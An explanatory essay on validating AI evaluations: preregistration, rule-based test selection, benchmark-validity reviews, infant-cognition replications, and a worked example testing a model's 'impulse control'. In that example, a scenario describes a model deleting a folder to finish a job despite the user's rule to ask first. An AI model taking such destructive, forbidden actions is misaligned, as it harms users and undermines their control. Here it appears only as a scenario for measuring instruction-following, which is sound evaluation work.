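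Committing in advance protects against selecting results to suit a conclusion. Misreading what a test measures takes different safeguards.

### Committing before the results are in

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, tests and analysis plan before collecting data. Many psychologists adopted it after attempts to replicate published experiments often failed. In a large project from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others. This is consistent with preregistration curbing selective reporting, although researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

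Vaccaro also shows how much room an AI experiment can leave for selection. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number, using 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions differed in the model family, the system prompt, the questions, how the number appeared and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed strong anchoring in the wrong direction. A researcher could truthfully report that three models from different companies all had the human bias while leaving out the versions in which they did not.

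Researchers who use Vaccaro's template to preregister such experiments specify the exact model version, the settings, the full prompts, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They also have to decide beforehand how to handle refusals, which would settle what to do in the earlier example of a model that refuses a fifth of a personality questionnaire. If they plan to try several models or prompts, they list and report all of them. They can still adapt the test to the model if they register the rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a trial run exceeds 90%.

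The economist John Horton and others doubt that this is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep searching for a version that works. Sceptical readers can also run their own versions cheaply, but they would have to guess which ones the researcher had tried and dropped, and few reviewers have time for that.

A more serious problem is that a researcher can try different prompts and models first, then preregister the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but it relies on an honest answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a rule that depends less on honesty. The researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first suitable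 model released afterwards, so the prompts can't have been tuned to that model.

They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day did about half the time. The researchers used 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects, such as a model choosing the second day at least 53% of the time. Of 23 false effects in the first task, 17 disappeared with the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the second. In a test the researchers had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared. Real effects they added to the diary data survived about as well as when they measured the same model again.

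The result for the diaries is close to what luck would produce. A hundred coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would fail to recur, compared with the 73% the researchers found. The rule evidently removes lucky results, which is useful, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it would stop a prompt that biases every model in the same direction. The rule also suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one product, because the final test is always on a different model.

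### Choosing tests by a rule

Even with preregistration, a company can register only the tests that suit its model. One remedy is to define a pool of tests and draw from it by a stated rule. For example, a team could list every published memory task with human data, sort the tasks by type, and draw two of each type at random. The choice of pool can still be biased, but this is easier to see because a critic can point to a missing task before anyone knows how the model would have done on it.

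Letting the critic help write the list is better still. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. Kosinski and Ullman, for instance, could have agreed on 200 new stories, the true-belief controls, and the score at which each would change his mind. Neither could then have rejected the test because of the result. But opponents may only be able to agree on a narrow question. They could settle whether GPT-4 handles transparent containers and still disagree about whether it understands minds.

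Whatever rule the testers follow, their report has to list every test, prompt and model version they tried, including the failures, because a pass means little when readers don't know how many attempts there were.

### Seven requirements for human tests

Psychologists already use most of the safeguards against misreading a score. Löhn and colleagues took seven requirements from the professional standards for psychological testing and checked how many of the 25 studies in their review met them.

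| Requirement | What the 25 studies did |
|---|---|
| Reliability: scores stay stable when researchers repeat or reword the test | 12 looked into it in some form |
| Validity: evidence supports the intended reading of the score | 7 looked into it in some form |
| Suitability: the model can handle the format | All made a reasonable effort |
| Unseen material: the model has not met the items in training | 9 changed the items or wrote new ones |
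| Validity for every model in a comparison | 1 of the 10 studies with several models examined this thoroughly |
| Valid translations | 1 of the 2 studies in several languages used validated ones |
| Transparency: others can repeat the test | 2 met this fully |

No study met all the requirements, even though Löhn and colleagues gave full marks for any evidence at all. Transparency was hard to achieve because many of the studies used company models. Researchers can publish their code and settings, but they can't guarantee that the company will keep the model available.

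The requirements can also conflict. Rewording an item makes it less likely that the model has memorised the answer, but the new item may no longer measure the same thing. Only one of the nine studies that changed their items provided evidence that the new items still worked. Its researchers gave a model the original and reworded versions of an anxiety questionnaire and found that the answers correlated and the total scores did not differ significantly. If the scores had differed, the researchers would have needed people's answers to both versions to tell whether memorisation or a change in what the questions measured was the cause.

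### The review of 445 benchmarks

The Oxford-led review *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in AI benchmarks in general. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit the review's criteria, leaving 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

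The experts answered a fixed list of questions about what each paper's benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims. A random sample of 46 papers got a second review. The average agreement between the two reviews was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the reviews agreed about 76% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

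| Recommendation | Related finding |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78% gave a definition, but 48% of the definitions were contested |
| Measure that and nothing else | 21% required answers in a structured format, which can itself be hard for models |
| Choose items that represent the whole task | 39% relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to get |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 43% took items from existing benchmarks |
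| Prepare for contamination | 38% used human exams or other existing sources, which models may have seen |
| Compare models with statistical methods | 16% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test |
| Analyse the errors | – |
| Justify the benchmark's construct validity | 53% offered some evidence |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 32% compared models with people. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

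Bean and colleagues illustrate the third recommendation with AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. To guard against contamination, they recommend keeping some items secret and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps detect a benchmark in training data. An error analysis can show whether a test measures what it should. If most of a model's mistakes on a reasoning test are formatting errors, the test is partly measuring formatting.

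The lack of statistics matters because many published gaps between models are small. If one model gets 82% of 500 questions right and another gets 80%, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the order could easily reverse on a different set of 500 questions.

They also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. They conclude that it is a generally valid test of school maths, although scores fell considerably on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. They find it less satisfactory as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

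The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of them influential. It also mostly records whether a paper addressed a problem, and a paper can define reasoning clearly but still test it badly. Bean, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, quotes an academic reviewer who called the recommendations, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". This makes the 16% figure worse, because researchers could have done better with existing methods.

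In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the validity of 56 benchmarks by testing whether those meant to measure the same thing ranked 53 models in the same order. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those for the same ability. This may partly be because the strongest models lead on almost everything.

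Their most practical finding is that models' accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A high BBQ score may therefore mainly mean that a model reads and reasons well. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing circle

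Researchers can complete a checklist and still miss another explanation for their result. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how developmental psychologists deal with this by repeatedly testing one another's explanations.

In 2007, J. Kiley Hamlin and two colleagues showed babies of six and ten months a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. A triangle pushed it to the top in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. Afterwards, nearly all the babies reached for the helper. The researchers ran controls to test simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and concluded that babies judge others by how they behave.

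Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top but not when it was pushed down, so the babies might just have liked bouncing. The researchers repeated the show and changed when the circle bounced. When it bounced only after being pushed down, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both scenes, their choices were evenly split.

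Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the new puppets also lacked the original circle's upward gaze. In the original show, the circle looked up the hill as it climbed, which showed the babies what it was trying to do. Without that gaze, they might not have understood that anyone was helping. Hamlin tested the two cues against each other in new experiments and concluded that the gaze, rather than the bouncing, explained the preference for helpers.

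Other groups then tried to repeat the basic result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. If 80% of infants preferred helpers, a result that low would occur in about one in 7,000 studies. If 65% did, it would occur in about 6% of studies, so the result does not rule out a weak preference.

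A much larger project, ManyBabies4, had a journal accept its plan in principle before it began, which removes the temptation to look for a publishable result. Hamlin took part, although the project was testing her own finding. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), which first appeared in 2024, combined data from 37 laboratories and found that infants showed no significant preference for the helper. The infants watched videos instead of live puppets, but Hamlin had reported success with videos in 2015, so the format does not obviously explain the result.

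After this result, the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that babies judge behaviour. Babies may still do so, and the result doesn't show that bouncing explained the original finding. Reaching this point took 17 years, and at each step someone proposed a specific alternative explanation and tested it.

Mitchell considers this kind of exchange essential and says that it is rare in AI evaluation. The dispute over Kosinski's false-belief stories is one of the exceptions, but GPT-3.5 became unavailable before Pi and colleagues had finished testing their explanation of its errors. Baby researchers don't have this problem, because they can always test other six-month-olds.

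### A worked example: "good impulse control"

Suppose a team wants to announce that its new model, M, "has good impulse control". The figures in this example are invented.

**The claim.** In people, impulse control includes holding back a habitual response, waiting for a larger reward and not acting rashly when upset. The team tests only the first, because its product carries out instructions in office software. It defines this as following an instruction when a habit or an easier option favours a different response. The claim becomes "M follows such instructions about as reliably as adults do".

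"About as reliably" needs a number. Each task has matching items, where habit and instruction lead to the same answer, and conflicting items, where they don't. The team measures how much more the conflict costs M than it costs people:

$$\text{extra cost} = (M_{\text{matching}} - M_{\text{conflicting}}) - (\text{people}_{\text{matching}} - \text{people}_{\text{conflicting}}).$$

The claim passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the extra cost is below five percentage points and fails if it is all above five. Otherwise the result is undecided.

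The team starts with a pool of 20 published conflict tasks that have human data and that M can take as text. It leaves out go/no-go tasks, explaining in the preregistration that people's mistakes on them come largely from time pressure. A critic who doubts the claim adds four tasks. The team then uses the next public lottery numbers to draw six of the 24, so nobody can suspect it of repeating the draw to get tasks it prefers.

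For each task, the team writes 100 matching and 100 conflicting items that have never appeared online. M takes them with the settings and tools customers will have. The instructions come in ten wordings, spread evenly over the items, and the team checks that M can state each instruction correctly. A sample of 200 adults takes the same items with the same instructions and practice, and without a time limit.

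The team should also score some very simple programs. A program that guesses between two options gets 50% of both the matching and the conflicting items right, so it would pass because conflict doesn't lower its accuracy. The team therefore adds a rule that M must get at least 90% of the matching items right.

**The result.** M gets 98% of the matching items and 92% of the conflicting ones right, and the adults get 98% and 94%. The extra cost is two points. If the adults' own cost has a standard error of 0.8 points and M's answers are independent, the standard error of the extra cost is

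$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{600} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{600} + 0.008^2} \approx 0.015.$$

The interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, so the claim narrowly passes. With half as many items for M, the upper end would have been 5.8 and the result undecided. The team should have done this calculation before choosing the number of items.

Finally, the team tests behaviour by giving M and 30 other models realistic office jobs, each with a tempting shortcut that would break an instruction. In one, the disk is full and deleting a folder would finish the job at once, but the user has told the model not to delete anything without asking. If models with lower conflict costs also break fewer instructions in these jobs, that is some evidence that the test scores help predict how models behave at work.

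| Result | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| M gets 92% of the conflicting items right, with no human comparison | "M got 92% of these items right." |
| M also passes the comparison with adults | "On six tasks drawn from a list of 24, M followed instructions that conflict with habit about as reliably as adults without time pressure." |
| Scores also predict behaviour in the office jobs, and M does well in both | "M is good at keeping to instructions in the kinds of work we tested." |
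| M does well on matching items but fails the comparison | "M gives in to habit more often than adults do on these tasks." |
| M does badly on matching items too | "These tasks can't tell us whether M can resist a habit." |

None of these results justifies the original sentence. "Impulse control" suggests that M has urges and restrains them as a person does, and that claim would need evidence about what happens inside the model. The third sentence is less exciting but more useful to a customer.

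Even that sentence may not be enough. If M gives in to habit on 8% of conflicting items, it may do only slightly worse than adults, but no company would accept that error rate for deleting files. To be 95% confident that M breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 times, the company would need to see about 3,000 trials on the job itself without a breach, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$.

### Repairing human tests or building new ones

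The team in this example repaired human tests, but Sühr and colleagues would rather researchers built tests specifically for AI. They argue that the traits that describe how people differ may not describe how models differ. Anxiety, for example, may not be a meaningful trait in a language model, while other traits may exist only in models. They recommend keeping psychology's methods, including its professional standards for tests, but developing the traits and test items from scratch.

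*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, had already made a similar proposal for a different reason. Developers who know what an IQ test contains can work out the solutions and write them into a program, much as happened with the ANALOGY program in the 1960s. The paper therefore recommends new tests of how well a system acquires skills, and advises against testing what it already knows.

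The questionnaire by Contreras is a good test of the AI-specific approach. Its five factors, such as deference and guardedness, were clearly different from the Big Five, yet its scores hardly matched the models' behaviour. Contreras also wrote short multiple-choice scenarios on the same topics as the ordinary statements, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The problem therefore can't be only that tests borrow human traits. Asking models to describe themselves seems to be a large part of it, so new tests should score their behaviour.

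Makers of AI-specific tests also have to decide what counts as one test-taker. Löhn and colleagues point out that researchers have treated a single model both as an individual and as a population. Neither fits well, because a model can contradict itself from one prompt to the next, as different people would, but on some questions it gives the same answer every time, as one person might. Contreras ran each of 25 models 30 times and weighted the runs so that each model counted as one test-taker. Counting all 750 runs separately would have made the results look far more certain.

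It is equally unclear which population a sample of models should represent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them are variants of a few originals. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, and scores within a family correlate at $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated models. Fifty models in families of five, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 12. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their confidence intervals. That makes the uncertainty more honest, but it doesn't say which models belong in the population, and next year's may differ from all of them.

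The better strategy depends on the claim. Comparing a model with people requires a test that works for both, and a repaired human test is usually the best starting point because the human evidence already exists. That advantage matters much less when comparing models with each other or predicting how one will behave at work. For example, a company choosing between two models for customer service does not need to know how extraverted either would be by human standards.

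### Costs, limits and signs of change

The main practical difficulty is that companies release new models faster than researchers can study them. The 20 models in Thomas and colleagues' study came from four companies and appeared within ten months, with a typical gap of ten days between releases. By the time a careful study with a human comparison has passed peer review, developers will usually have replaced the models it describes. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing a test that others can run on new models, but developers can then train on its items.

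Keeping items secret only partly solves this. To test a closed model, researchers usually have to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company could keep them. A company can also change a model without changing its name, so a second team that repeats the study may be testing something else. Vaccaro recommends recording the date of access and saving every prompt and answer. This lets others check the analysis, but not rerun the test on a model that no longer exists.

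Cost is a weaker excuse for leaving out people than for incomplete validation. Contreras paid 151 raters $2.50 a session, or about $380 if each did one session. Validation takes much more expert time. A small team may not be able to do all of it, but it can still make a narrower claim.

Preregistration also can't fix a bad test. Contreras preregistered the questionnaire study, and the scores were still a poor guide to behaviour. The advance plan made that negative result credible, since nobody could suspect Contreras of choosing the comparison after seeing the results.

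Some evidence suggests that safeguards have changed individual studies. Kosinski added control stories after his first version drew criticism, and Pi and colleagues preregistered most of their altered stories. Studies of AI personality now often test whether the questionnaire works before interpreting the scores, but few of the 25 studies from 2022 and 2023 did. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations, which includes whether the test's developers publicly registered their design before building it and what claim the test should support.

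Routine practice seems to have changed less. Ten months after the review of 445 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues wrote that few benchmarks, if any, had been properly checked for construct validity. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether its recommendations had any effect. Repeating it with the same questions on papers from 2026 would show whether more than 16% now report how uncertain their scores are.
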